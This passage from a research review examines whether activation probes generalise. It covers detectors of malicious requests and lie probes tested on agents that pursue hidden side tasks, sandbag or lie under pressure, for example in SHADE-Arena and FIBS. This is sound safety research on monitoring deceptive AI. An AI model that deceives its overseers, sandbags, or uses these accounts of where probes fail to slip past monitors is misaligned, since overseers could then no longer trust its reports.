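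Depth does not explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed, since they probed late layers. The older model they used may be part of the reason, as Bao and colleagues argue. The pessimistic view of negation is therefore right for a badly chosen layer or a weak model, but it understates how well probes handle negation in the middle layers of a more capable model.

Counting was a more persistent problem. Probes trained on plain facts transferred poorly to counts over five cities, as did probes trained on a simpler counting task. A probe trained on statements about two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city statements, whereas one trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained usable information about whether the count was right, but training on the simpler task did not produce a probe that used it. Accuracy already dropped with lists of three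 cities, where a model can no longer just check whether both cities are in the named country.

Probe performance declines similarly in arithmetic, but possibly for a different reason. Probes trained on sums with one operation did worse on sums with two and worse still on sums with three. Training on two operations gave an AUROC below 0.65 on three. Even a probe trained on the harder sums had trouble separating true statements from false ones, so the model may not have worked out the answers. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers. Harder statements were also longer, which may have contributed to the decline.

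One of their results is evidence against the strong form of the view. A probe trained only on one-operation sums classified the simple factual statements with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25. "37 + 15 = 52" has almost no wording in common with "The city of Paris is in France", so a probe that had learned only surface features of its training set should have failed.

The prompt also affected the directions and how well the probes transferred. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the extra words. Probes trained on two-operation sums had transferred weakly to simple facts, but with instructions of this kind they reached an average AUROC of 0.96. Transfer to counting stayed poor with every prompt in all four models, including the largest, though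 the models span only 2 to 9 billion parameters.

### Do probes recognise malicious requests?

A probe that ranks new inputs well may still give misleading scores. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether an answer a model reaches partway through its reasoning is correct. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on logic puzzles ranked answers to competition mathematics as well as one trained on that mathematics (AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80). But its probabilities were off by 0.31 on average, compared with 0.10 for the probe trained on mathematics.

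The difference between a good ranking and a good threshold is central to a dispute about probes that detect malicious requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the malicious ones from one of two other datasets. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out examples from the same datasets. They report that it fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on three new datasets, though their detailed results include smaller drops, down to 4 points, all on harmless requests.

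Measuring accuracy separately on each new dataset makes the largest drops look worse than they are, because each dataset contains only one class. Dolly is all harmless, while HarmBench and AdvBench are all malicious. Accuracy on HarmBench is therefore recall at the threshold learned in training, and accuracy on Dolly is 100% minus the false positive rate. A probe that labeled every input harmless would score 0% on HarmBench and 100% on Dolly, although it is no worse than guessing overall. Pairing each malicious dataset with Dolly gives balanced accuracies between 45% and 64%, about 35 to 55 points below accuracy on familiar data.

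That is still a severe failure, and the threshold can't explain all of it. In 14 of the 28 pairings of a probe with a malicious dataset, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless requests than of the malicious ones. The probe for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, trained with the ForbiddenQuestions dataset, flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. A probe that ranked requests well would not produce these results just because its threshold was badly placed.

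Larger models did not help consistently either. With the other malicious training set, BeaverTailsEval, recall on AdvBench was 41.7% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 16.7% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The false positive rates on Dolly were almost equal, at 14.0% and 14.4%, so the larger model's probe was clearly worse. Qwen2.5 showed no steady trend over three sizes. The models did have the relevant knowledge. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the smaller ones directly whether a request was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each dataset.

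Several further tests looked for the superficial cues that the probes might be using:

- **Word counts.** A simple classifier that sees only which words and short phrases occur in a request had an accuracy of 84% to 100% on familiar data. This shows that wording is enough to separate the datasets, though not that the probes rely on it.
- **The first layer.** Probes on first-layer activations, before the model has done much processing, were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data.
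- **Harmless copies.** GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of malicious requests and kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests.
- **Alarming words.** On safe questions such as "How to kill a Python process", the false positive rate was between 40% and 80%.

The harmless copies and alarming words are the best evidence, because they contain the cue without the harm. The results on rephrased copies are less convincing. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless copies, the probes correctly accepted 83% to 100% of them, and Wang and colleagues infer that the probes had been reacting to the phrasing of the instructions. But these probes also accept most malicious requests from unfamiliar datasets, so they may accept nearly anything that looks new. Rephrasing harmful requests in the same way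 would distinguish the two explanations.

David and Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, offer a partial reply in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They used 13 datasets and held out one at a time. They ranked the malicious requests in each held-out dataset against a shared pool of harmless ones, which avoids both the single-class problem and the fixed threshold. They also measured recall at a false positive rate of 1%. The table gives their results for ordinary linear probes on the two malicious datasets that Wang and colleagues used.

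| Model | AdvBench: AUROC | AdvBench: recall | HarmBench: AUROC | HarmBench: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | 77.7% | 0.809 | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.987 | 60.8% | 0.891 | 31.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.980 | 21.0% | 0.851 | 16.8% |

The probes rank requests far better than the near-zero accuracies in the earlier study suggest. The improvement could come from the fairer measure, the broader training data or both, since David and Fomin trained their probes on many datasets and Wang and colleagues trained theirs on one pair. Recall is less encouraging. For Gemma, AUROC on AdvBench is 0.98 but recall is only 21%, because a few high-scoring harmless requests push the threshold above most of the malicious ones.

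In their main experiment, David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input, and read the activation at the end of the instruction. This raised AUROC, averaged over the held-out datasets, by up to 0.04. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well for ranking as "malicious" and "benign", so the gain in ranking doesn't depend on words about attacks in the instruction. At the strict threshold, however, recall on Llama rose by 19.6 points with the meaningful labels and fell by 8.4 with the meaningless ones. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

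They also compared the directions that separate each source of malicious requests from harmless ones. In Gemma these were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.18, as expected if each probe learned its own dataset. Adding a classification instruction raised the average to 0.90. In Llama and Qwen, a direction averaged over the other sources separated a new source from harmless requests well without any instruction, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.96. The three models are similar in size but differ considerably in whether malicious requests share a direction, so a result from one is a poor guide to the others.

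### Language proficiency across nine collections of texts

Wang and colleagues compared model sizes on only a few test sets. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* provides a broader comparison, covering seven models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters. These are embedding models, which turn a text into a vector for tasks such as search. The probes predicted learners' proficiency levels from essays in seven languages, drawn from nine collections. The researchers held out a random fifth of the essays in one test and a whole collection in the other.

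They scored the probes by quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises a prediction by the square of its distance from the assigned level. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The probes averaged 0.587 on familiar collections and 0.379 on unseen ones. A baseline that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length scored 0.446 and 0.336. The probes therefore beat this baseline by 0.141 on familiar collections but by only 0.043 on unseen ones.

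Three of the models belong to the Qwen3 family and differ mainly in size, which allows a cleaner comparison. The scores below are for each probe's best layer.

| Probe and test data | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five probes, familiar | 0.684 | 0.705 | 0.712 |
| Average of five probes, unseen | 0.427 | 0.452 | 0.453 |
| Linear regression, unseen | 0.451 | 0.404 | 0.377 |
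| Small neural network (regression), unseen | 0.435 | 0.464 | 0.512 |

As model size increased, transfer to unseen collections got steadily worse for linear regression and steadily better for the small neural network. The decline for linear regression probably reflects overfitting more than any change in how the models represent proficiency. Activations in the largest model have 4,096 numbers, and all nine collections together contain only 6,049 essays, so the probe has almost as many weights as training examples. However, the small neural network improved despite having even more weights. Outside the Qwen3 family, the highest score of any probe on unseen collections, 0.520, came from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

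The labels may explain some of the drop in the probes' scores on unseen collections. One collection takes each essay's level from the course the learner attended, and others average three raters' judgements, so even a perfect measure of proficiency would not match some labels. But the baseline was scored against the same labels and lost about a quarter of its score on unseen collections, while the probes lost more than a third.

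## The view that the training data decides

In the example with truth and style, training the probe on both styles corrected its errors. Some researchers think most failures on new inputs are like this. In their view, models usually represent the property well enough, and a probe fails because its training examples were too narrow, something else varied along with the label, or the probe was poorly designed. A larger model would not fix any of these problems.

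Probes trained directly on difficult data provide the simplest evidence that a model's activations contain the information. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B scenarios from ten existing deception datasets and recorded its honest and deceptive responses. Probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A standard lie probe trained on other data averaged only 0.689. However, the high scores may partly reflect each dataset's quirks, because those probes were trained and tested on examples from the same dataset.

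This view may also be hard to disprove, since any failure can be blamed on something missing from the probe's training data. It can be tested only on kinds of input that the training data left out. If it is right, a probe trained on broad, balanced data should do well on such inputs, and better than a probe trained on narrow data.

### Text written to order

Lies are rare in ordinary use, so researchers often train probes on text that a model was told to write or on off-policy text, which another model wrote. In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects probes. They studied eight behaviours and four ways of producing the training text, which differed in who wrote it and in what led the model to show the behaviour. The method of production affected probe performance, by an amount that depended on the behaviour.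 A change of domain usually reduced performance more. Probes for some behaviours still worked in a new domain, but those for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) did not. Off-policy text from the domain where a probe will be used was therefore a safer choice than on-policy text (the model's own) from a different domain.

Kirch and colleagues also propose a test for behaviours that lack natural examples. The researcher trains a probe on off-policy text and tests it on responses the model gave when it had an incentive to show the behaviour. Success on this test predicted success on other on-policy text. Based on their results, they expect deception and sandbagging probes to fail in real monitoring. The predictive rule rests on only eight behaviours, and checking the forecast would require the natural examples that researchers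 lack.

### A large set of balanced falsehoods

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI released FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a much broader training set of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Nineteen families mostly add a follow-up question to existing material, such as medical exam questions or claims about Wikipedia passages. Five contain turns from bargaining and deduction games, conversations in which a user pushes the model to abandon a correct answer, and conversations with a dishonest persona. The other four cover special cases such as misreported tool results and very long transcripts.

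Each label records whether the model believes the final answer is false. Establishing what a model believes is hard, so the researchers mostly used answers that contradict either something stated earlier in the transcript or a fact any competent model knows. The labels therefore don't depend on which model reads the transcript, and one dataset can train probes for many models.

The follow-up questions also balance the data. For example, after the assistant has answered a question, honestly or not, the user asks, "Did you respond truthfully just now?"

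| Earlier answer | Reply to the follow-up | Is the reply a falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Yes" | No |
| Honest | "No" | Yes |
| Deceptive | "Yes" | Yes |
| Deceptive | "No" | No |

Neither the earlier answer nor the reply predicts the label alone. Let b be +1 if the earlier answer was deceptive and −1 if it was honest, and let a be +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No". The reply is a falsehood exactly when ab = +1. Suppose the activation is

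x = b·u + a·v + ab·t,

where u, v and t are the directions for the earlier answer, the reply and falsehood. If all four cases are equally common, a and b average to zero among the falsehoods and also among the truthful replies. The two averages are then t and −t, and the difference-in-means direction is 2t. The directions u and v drop out, much as association did when Marks and Tegmark trained on statements and their negations.

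A linear probe can't compute the product ab from a and b, so in this idealised case it succeeds only if the model has already computed the product. A small neural network used as a probe could compute the product itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the model did. The real data only approximate the table, because the four cases have between 37,567 and 43,941 transcripts each and only a third of the follow-up replies are fixed phrases that can appear word for word under both labels.

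Hollinsworth and colleagues cleaned the labels by having four inexpensive language models judge the candidate transcripts and keeping only those on which all four agreed with the label. They estimate that 0.74% of the remaining labels are wrong, based on comparison with the judgments of another model, Claude Fable 5. The true error rate could be higher, because for 13 of the families they had revised the judges' instructions partly to match how Fable resolved ambiguous cases. Filtering by agreement also tends to remove borderline falsehoods, which a monitor in use would still encounter.

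### Four probes on transcripts of agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four probe designs. The table gives their size on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from Alibaba, and their AUROC on held-out transcripts from the same 28 families.

| Probe | How it uses the activations | Trainable weights | AUROC, familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | Averages six linear probes, one per layer, at one token | 24,582 | 0.925 |
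| MLPEnsemble | Does the same with six small neural networks | 6,294,534 | 0.956 |
| EFC | Combines the layers, then uses the mean and covariance over tokens | 3,178,881 | 0.997 |
| Axial | Runs a small transformer across tokens and layers | 7,347,969 | 0.998 |

For the two ensembles, the AUROC is the average over the six separate probes.

The unfamiliar test was SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools to complete a task over many steps. In half the runs, the agent's instructions also include a hidden side task. The probes' training data consisted of conversations and games, with few examples of tool use. After each step, the researchers appended the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored two prefilled answers, "No" and "Yes". The step's score was the score for "No" minus the score for "Yes".

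The subtraction removes whatever the setting adds to both scores. Suppose a falsehood adds 2 to the probe's score and a long coding transcript adds 5, whether or not the answer is true. An honest agent's "No" in a coding transcript scores 5 and a dishonest agent's "No" in a short transcript scores 2, so the honest agent wrongly scores higher. The honest agent's "Yes" would be false and score 7, so its difference is 5 − 7 = −2. The dishonest agent's "Yes" would be true and score 0, so its difference is 2 − 0 = 2, and the dishonest agent correctly scores higher.

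The best AUROC on SHADE-Arena was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the transcript as text. Probe design mattered less here than on familiar data, and the four designs scored within 0.05 of one another on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, a very large open model from Moonshot AI, where EFC and the axial probe scored 0.98, MLPEnsemble 0.94 and LinearEnsemble 0.89.

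A probe might do well simply by noticing that the agent's instructions mention a side task. The step counts for Kimi K3 put a limit on this explanation. Positive steps are those from the first side-task action onwards. The negatives are 9,482 steps from honest runs and 3,915 steps that precede the first side-task action in the other runs. A detector that responded only to the instructions would separate the positives perfectly from the honest runs and be guessing on the early steps, for an AUROC of

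(9,482 × 1 + 3,915 × 0.5) / 13,397 ≈ 0.85.

The best probes did much better. But positive steps always come later in a run than the early negatives, so a probe that also responded to transcript length could exceed 0.85 without detecting any falsehood.

### More examples or more kinds of lie

To measure the effect of the amount of training data, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the same probes on sets of 3,000 to 152,980 transcripts. The smaller sets had equal numbers from each family. AUROC on SHADE-Arena was still rising at the largest size. The table shows the gain from the last increase, from 39,000 to 152,980 transcripts. Nemotron-3 Ultra is a large open model from Nvidia.

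| Probe | Qwen3.5-397B | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | +0.003 | +0.007 | +0.004 |
| MLPEnsemble | +0.006 | +0.175 | +0.005 |
| Axial | +0.010 | +0.026 | +0.004 |
| EFC | +0.007 | +0.002 | +0.0005 |

Nine of the twelve gains have a 95% interval above zero. Most of the gains are small, but AUROC was already high, and going from 0.97 to 0.98 removes a third of the wrongly ordered pairs. The gain of 0.175 may have more to do with the training settings than with the data. The researchers chose those settings on Qwen3.5-397B, and on Kimi K3 those settings worked poorly for the MLPEnsemble probe.

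Throughout the comparison, probes with more training data were also trained for longer. Each probe went through its data once, in batches of 32, so the smallest training set gave about 94 weight updates and the largest about 4,780. Some of the improvement may come from the extra updates rather than the extra data. Repeating the smaller sets until the number of updates matched would separate the two effects.

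Another experiment tested breadth more directly by fixing the number of transcripts and varying the number of families. Its results are less favourable to the view. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained 640 probes on Qwen3.5-397B and made 108 comparisons between a larger and a smaller number of families. Only 16 showed a clear gain from more families, and one showed a clear loss. Nearly all the gains came with 6,000 transcripts, mostly in comparisons with a single family, and those gains were at most 0.049 AUROC. With 39,000 transcripts, going from 14 families to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. With 3,000, the results varied too much to tell whether more families helped.

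So the number of kinds of lie made little difference to detection in agents' transcripts. Balance within each family may matter more, since most families contain all four combinations in the table of follow-up replies. This is a conjecture, because the researchers did not train probes on an unbalanced version of the data.

### Lie detectors that did not transfer

Two months earlier, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had reached a much more discouraging result in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They suspected that earlier detectors failed because they were trained on lies written by other models. They therefore built 12 settings that lead a model to lie in its own words, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. In the factual settings, they asked a question neutrally to learn what the model believed, then asked it again under pressure,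 such as by casting the model as a spokesperson with a reputation to protect. If the second answer contradicted the belief, it was a candidate lie, and GPT-5 decided whether it counted as one.

They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models instead of training probes. The models were trained to answer whether a transcript contained a lie, using half of the lie types, and were tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the held-out types, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Combining datasets to make training more diverse did not help.

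Detectors transferred between lies that were similar on the surface. Those trained on models that denied being able to draw pictures with text characters also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose, since both involve a claimed lack of ability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play, and those trained on other lie types almost never detected sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

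Neither study found much benefit from adding more kinds of lie to the training data, so their results are closer than their headlines suggest. They differ on how well a detector works on a kind of input it was not trained on.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

**Fine-tuning.** Hopkins and colleagues limit their negative result to fine-tuned detectors and say that activation-based methods may do better. Fine-tuning changes the model, so it could damage a general ability to recognise lies while teaching the model to recognise particular settings. This is conjecture, because no one has trained probes and fine-tuned detectors on the same lies. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because probes on unmodified models fail in similar ways. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a linear probe on role-played lies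 and measured an AUROC of only 0.606 on sandbagging.

**Number of examples.** Hopkins and colleagues trained each detector on about 5,000 examples, a small fraction of the size of FIBS. But most of the improvement came within the first 400, and further training did not close the gap on held-out types. It is still unknown whether 150,000 examples would close it for the fine-tuned detectors. More data of a familiar kind can also slightly lower performance on other kinds. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes on at most ten spam emails and compared a balanced training set with one that had 1,750 legitimate emails. The additional legitimate emails raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by 9.3 percentage points on similar emails but lowered it by 3.1 points on text messages.

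**Label noise.** In the Hopkins study, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 53 of 65 examples (82%), while FIBS has an estimated error rate of 0.74% after filtering. This suggests that the Hopkins labels are far noisier, although the sample is tiny. GPT-5's review also changed about 25% of the Hopkins labels, but that figure isn't comparable with the FIBS error rate because those labels were corrected before the main experiments.

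Random noise can't explain the result, however. If a share ε of the labels in a balanced test set is flipped at random, a detector with a true AUROC of A has a measured AUROC of

(1 − 2ε)A + ε.

If a fraction ε of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect detector scores only 1 − ε. The fine-tuned detectors scored 0.95 on the lie types they were trained on, so at most about 5% of those labels can be wrong at random. If the held-out labels are equally accurate, correcting for 5% noise raises the held-out scores only from 0.70–0.75 to about 0.72–0.78.

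A more serious possibility is that the errors follow a pattern, which a detector can learn. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it when the user disagrees, without intending to mislead. If this is labelled a lie, the detector learns to recognise agreement, which does not help it detect other lies. Hopkins and colleagues suggest this explanation and two others: a model playing a spokesperson may temporarily hold different beliefs, or a model may be unable to tell why it gave an answer. They did not test any of the three directly.

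**Follow-up questions.** Both studies question the model about its own behaviour, but only Hollinsworth and colleagues compare two prefilled answers. They found that the comparison helped on politically sensitive topics in the larger Qwen models. The wording of the question also matters, especially on BashArena, a benchmark of system-administration tasks, where asking specifically about a hidden side task raised AUROC by up to 0.12 over the more general question. An operator who doesn't know what to ask about would not get the full benefit. Prefilled answers could explain part of the gap between the studies, but no one has tried them on the 12 settings.

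The difference between the test sets is the most plausible explanation, though it too is untested. In SHADE-Arena, the transcript contains the evidence that the agent's denial is false, as most FIBS transcripts do. The agents and tools are new, but the relationship between evidence and answer is familiar. In many of the 12 settings, however, the evidence is the model's belief, which the transcript doesn't state.

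Other results in the FIBS study count against this explanation. The same probes detected some falsehoods that could not be identified from a transcript, including denials of a hidden goal. In one test, a hint made the model change its answer to an exam question, much as a star beside an option did in one of the 12 settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered the same way all ten times without the hint, which excludes most cases where the answer changed by chance. Their probes did well on this test in all but the smallest models, so careful selection of examples may matter as much as where the evidence lies.

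The studies also used different models, and the fine-tuning experiments that gave clear results used models with at most 27 billion parameters. To compare the studies directly, researchers would need to train the FIBS probes on Gemma 3 and test them on the 12 settings. They would first have to exclude some training data, because one FIBS family already contains sycophancy, sandbagging and unfaithful explanations.

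### Keeping only some of the directions

If the right information is present but the probe learns the wrong direction, limiting the directions it can use might help. Yoo and Skapars tested this on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the probe on role-played lies and tested it on sandbagging and on two scenarios where a simulated trader could hide its use of inside information.

Their method starts from principal components, a set of perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. With v₁ to v₁₀₀ for the first 100 components and S for a chosen subset, the probe's score is

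Σ wⱼ(vⱼ · x) + b, summed over j in S.

Leaving out component j sets its weight to zero. If style lies mostly along that component, the probe can no longer use style, even when style separates the training examples perfectly.

To find out how much a good subset could help, Yoo and Skapars added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved AUROC on labelled target examples. They still fitted the probe's weights only on the role-played lies, and they measured the result on separate target examples. They then tried to choose components without target data. They had a language model describe each component from the training examples at its two extremes and rate how likely the component was to help detect deception elsewhere. They kept the 19 components with the top rating in two rounds.

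| Test | All activations | Chosen by description | Chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader's report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On the remaining test, in which the trader is asked to confirm an earlier denial, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, so there was little room for improvement.

The last column is good evidence for the view that the training data decides. About 14 directions, with weights learned only from role-play, detected sandbagging fairly well, so the ordinary probe's failure was not due to missing information. But finding those directions required labelled examples of sandbagging, and a monitor for an unfamiliar behaviour has no labelled examples of that behaviour. Choosing directions by description closed 78% of the gap for the trader's report and 25% for sandbagging.

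Activations also tended to vary little along the chosen components. The role-play probe relied most on components 7, 8, 11 and 12, whereas the subsets that transferred included components 57 and 62 for both tests in the table. This fits Kutluozen and colleagues' argument that a property can be readable while making up only a minor part of the activations. The result comes from one model and one source of training data, with only 231 clearly honest or deceptive examples.

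### Choosing the instruction pair

Natarajan and colleagues varied the prompts used to create the training data. They trained their probes on instruction pairs, in which the model receives the same factual statement once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learns to distinguish the two instructions. The researchers left out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't simply rely on whether the statement was true.

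They trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B with different combinations of instruction pair, factual statements, tokens and layer. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the choice of statements and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained almost the same share, 71.0%.

These percentages depend on the alternatives that the researchers tried. The instruction pairs covered many kinds of deception, but the statements were all simple facts, and the Gemma probes used only three layers. A wider choice of training text could have explained more. The result does show that changing the topic of the facts is a poor way to broaden this kind of probe. By contrast, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding four writing styles to the training data helped probes generalise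 to unseen styles.

No single instruction pair was best on every dataset. Over the ten datasets, the standard pair averaged 0.689, and the pair that did best on separate validation data averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of 16 deception-specific pairs for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this probably overstates performance on new data because the researchers chose each pair using the test results. When they chose a pair using half of a dataset, it was also the best pair on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

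They also generated responses showing each of the 16 kinds of deception and tested whether the matching pair worked best. The matching pair beat the standard pair for 12 kinds but ranked among the top three for only eight. Knowing the kind of deception in advance therefore helps, but less reliably than one might expect from the average of 0.797.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them most and build a probe for each, rather than seek a universal detector. Their evidence supports this for probes trained on one instruction pair and a few hundred simple facts. It is less informative about a probe trained on many kinds of falsehood at once, and the FIBS probes worked in several quite different settings. But the FIBS probes are built to detect only false statements, and a model can also mislead by leaving something out, so these probes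 are not universal deception detectors either.

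## Whether lies are easier to detect in larger models

If larger models represent truth more clearly, lies should be easier to detect in them. Four studies have compared lie probes across models ranging from 0.6 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and detection generally improved with size or capability. In all four, the researchers trained a new probe for each model. The results are therefore mainly evidence about whether the same method works on a larger model, and they don't show that a probe trained on one model works on another.

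### Arguments for the wrong answer

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Four came from the Qwen2.5 family, and two were versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for reasoning. Each model wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice exam questions. A linear probe then classified each argument as honest or deceptive from the activation at its last token.

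The probes' accuracy at detecting lies was near 0.5 in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, and between 0.8 and 0.9 in those with 7 or 14 billion. Accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network, so within this model family both the probing method and the best relative depth carried over from one size to another.

The larger models were also better at arguing deceptively. When the prompt asked for deception, an automated judge classed 66.5% of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% of the 14-billion-parameter model's. If the remaining responses were honest text mislabelled as deceptive, and all the labels on honest arguments were right, a perfect probe would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.83 on the smaller model and 0.90 on the larger. Mislabelled arguments therefore can't explain a balanced accuracy near 0.5, especially since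 the researchers filtered out arguments that did not follow the instructions.

A likelier explanation is that the smallest models often did not know the right answer. The filters applied to the questions and the wording of the arguments, not to what each model knew. A model that argues for a wrong answer without knowing it is wrong is not lying, so a probe has no lie to detect.

### Prompted lies in 31 models

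Cooney and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute dealt with this problem when they compared 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They first asked each model trivia questions under a neutral prompt and kept only the questions it answered correctly. Each model then answered its questions twice, once under a prompt that encouraged honesty and once under a prompt that led it to lie through instruction, pressure or role-play. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if someone challenged it. The test set had about 5,000 answers, from 64 prompts of each kind.

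The filter makes it likely that the model knew the truth, but a role-playing model may sincerely believe something false for the length of the conversation. The researchers therefore regard the test mainly as a way to compare detectors.

They compared four:

- The Apollo probe follows the design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It learns from simple facts that follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and averages its score over all the tokens of an answer.
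- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation where the model replies "yes" or "no" to the question whether it has just lied. Its training examples include models that lie and confess and models that lie and deny it, so a "no" can follow either a lie or an honest answer.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the answer. For each one it takes the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", and a logistic classifier uses the 50 differences. It needs no activations.
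- The reasoning judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the transcript, including any reasoning the model wrote before answering, but not the prompt that told the model to lie. It rates its confidence in a lie from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.

For the first three, the researchers trained a new probe on each model and set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. They used separate prompted lies to choose the layer and type of probe for each model, so the experiment does not test whether the best relative depth stays the same across models.

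Balanced accuracy rose with model capability for all four detectors. Capability was measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. The Spearman correlations between accuracy and the index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order. Both probes had a median balanced accuracy of about 0.87 on the more capable half of the models. On the less capable half, the medians were 0.83 for the Apollo probe and 0.77 for the Did-You-Lie probe.

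Larger models are not always more capable. Llama 3.3 70B has a capability index of 14 and Qwen3.5-4B has one of 27, and both probes did better on the smaller model. The trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 has the highest index, 54, but the probes scored 0.84 and 0.73 on it, below their 0.89 and 0.82 on Qwen3.5-4B. The results are no more regular when models from the same family are compared.

| Model | Capability index | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
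|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 15 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

In Gemma 4, the Apollo probe improves with each increase in model size, while the Did-You-Lie probe does worst on the largest model. In Qwen3, both probes do better on the 14-billion-parameter model than on the 32-billion one. The trend across all 31 models is therefore of little help in choosing between two particular models. Gemma 4 E2B is about as small as the models on which Boxo and colleagues' probes failed, and its scores suggest that small size alone does not rule out detection when the model knows the answer.

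The choice of training data affected scores about as much as the choice of model. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on the more varied instruction pairs from Natarajan and colleagues. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen3.6-27B and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on its same-sized predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B. The median over all models fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

The trend for the reasoning judge also has a simpler cause: three of the five models with the lowest indices don't write out reasoning before they answer. The judge scored between 0.53 and 0.60 on those three, Llama 3.3 and the two Gemma 3 models, and at least 0.74 on every other model with an index.

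### Nine models as agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their FIBS probes on nine models acting as agents in SHADE-Arena, where some agents have a hidden side task. They used the same six relative depths and training settings for every model. Every probe design had a far lower AUROC on the smallest model in each family than on the larger ones. The pattern is less regular at a strict threshold, with a false positive rate of 1%. The table gives recall at that threshold on the steps from the first side-task action onwards, for the two designs that read several tokens and layers together.

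| Model | Total parameters | EFC | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 2 billion | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 74.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 122 billion | 70.6% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 73.0% | 50.3% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 30 billion | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 120 billion | 32.9% | 38.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 550 billion | 29.1% | 29.9% |
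| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 64.5% | 61.2% |

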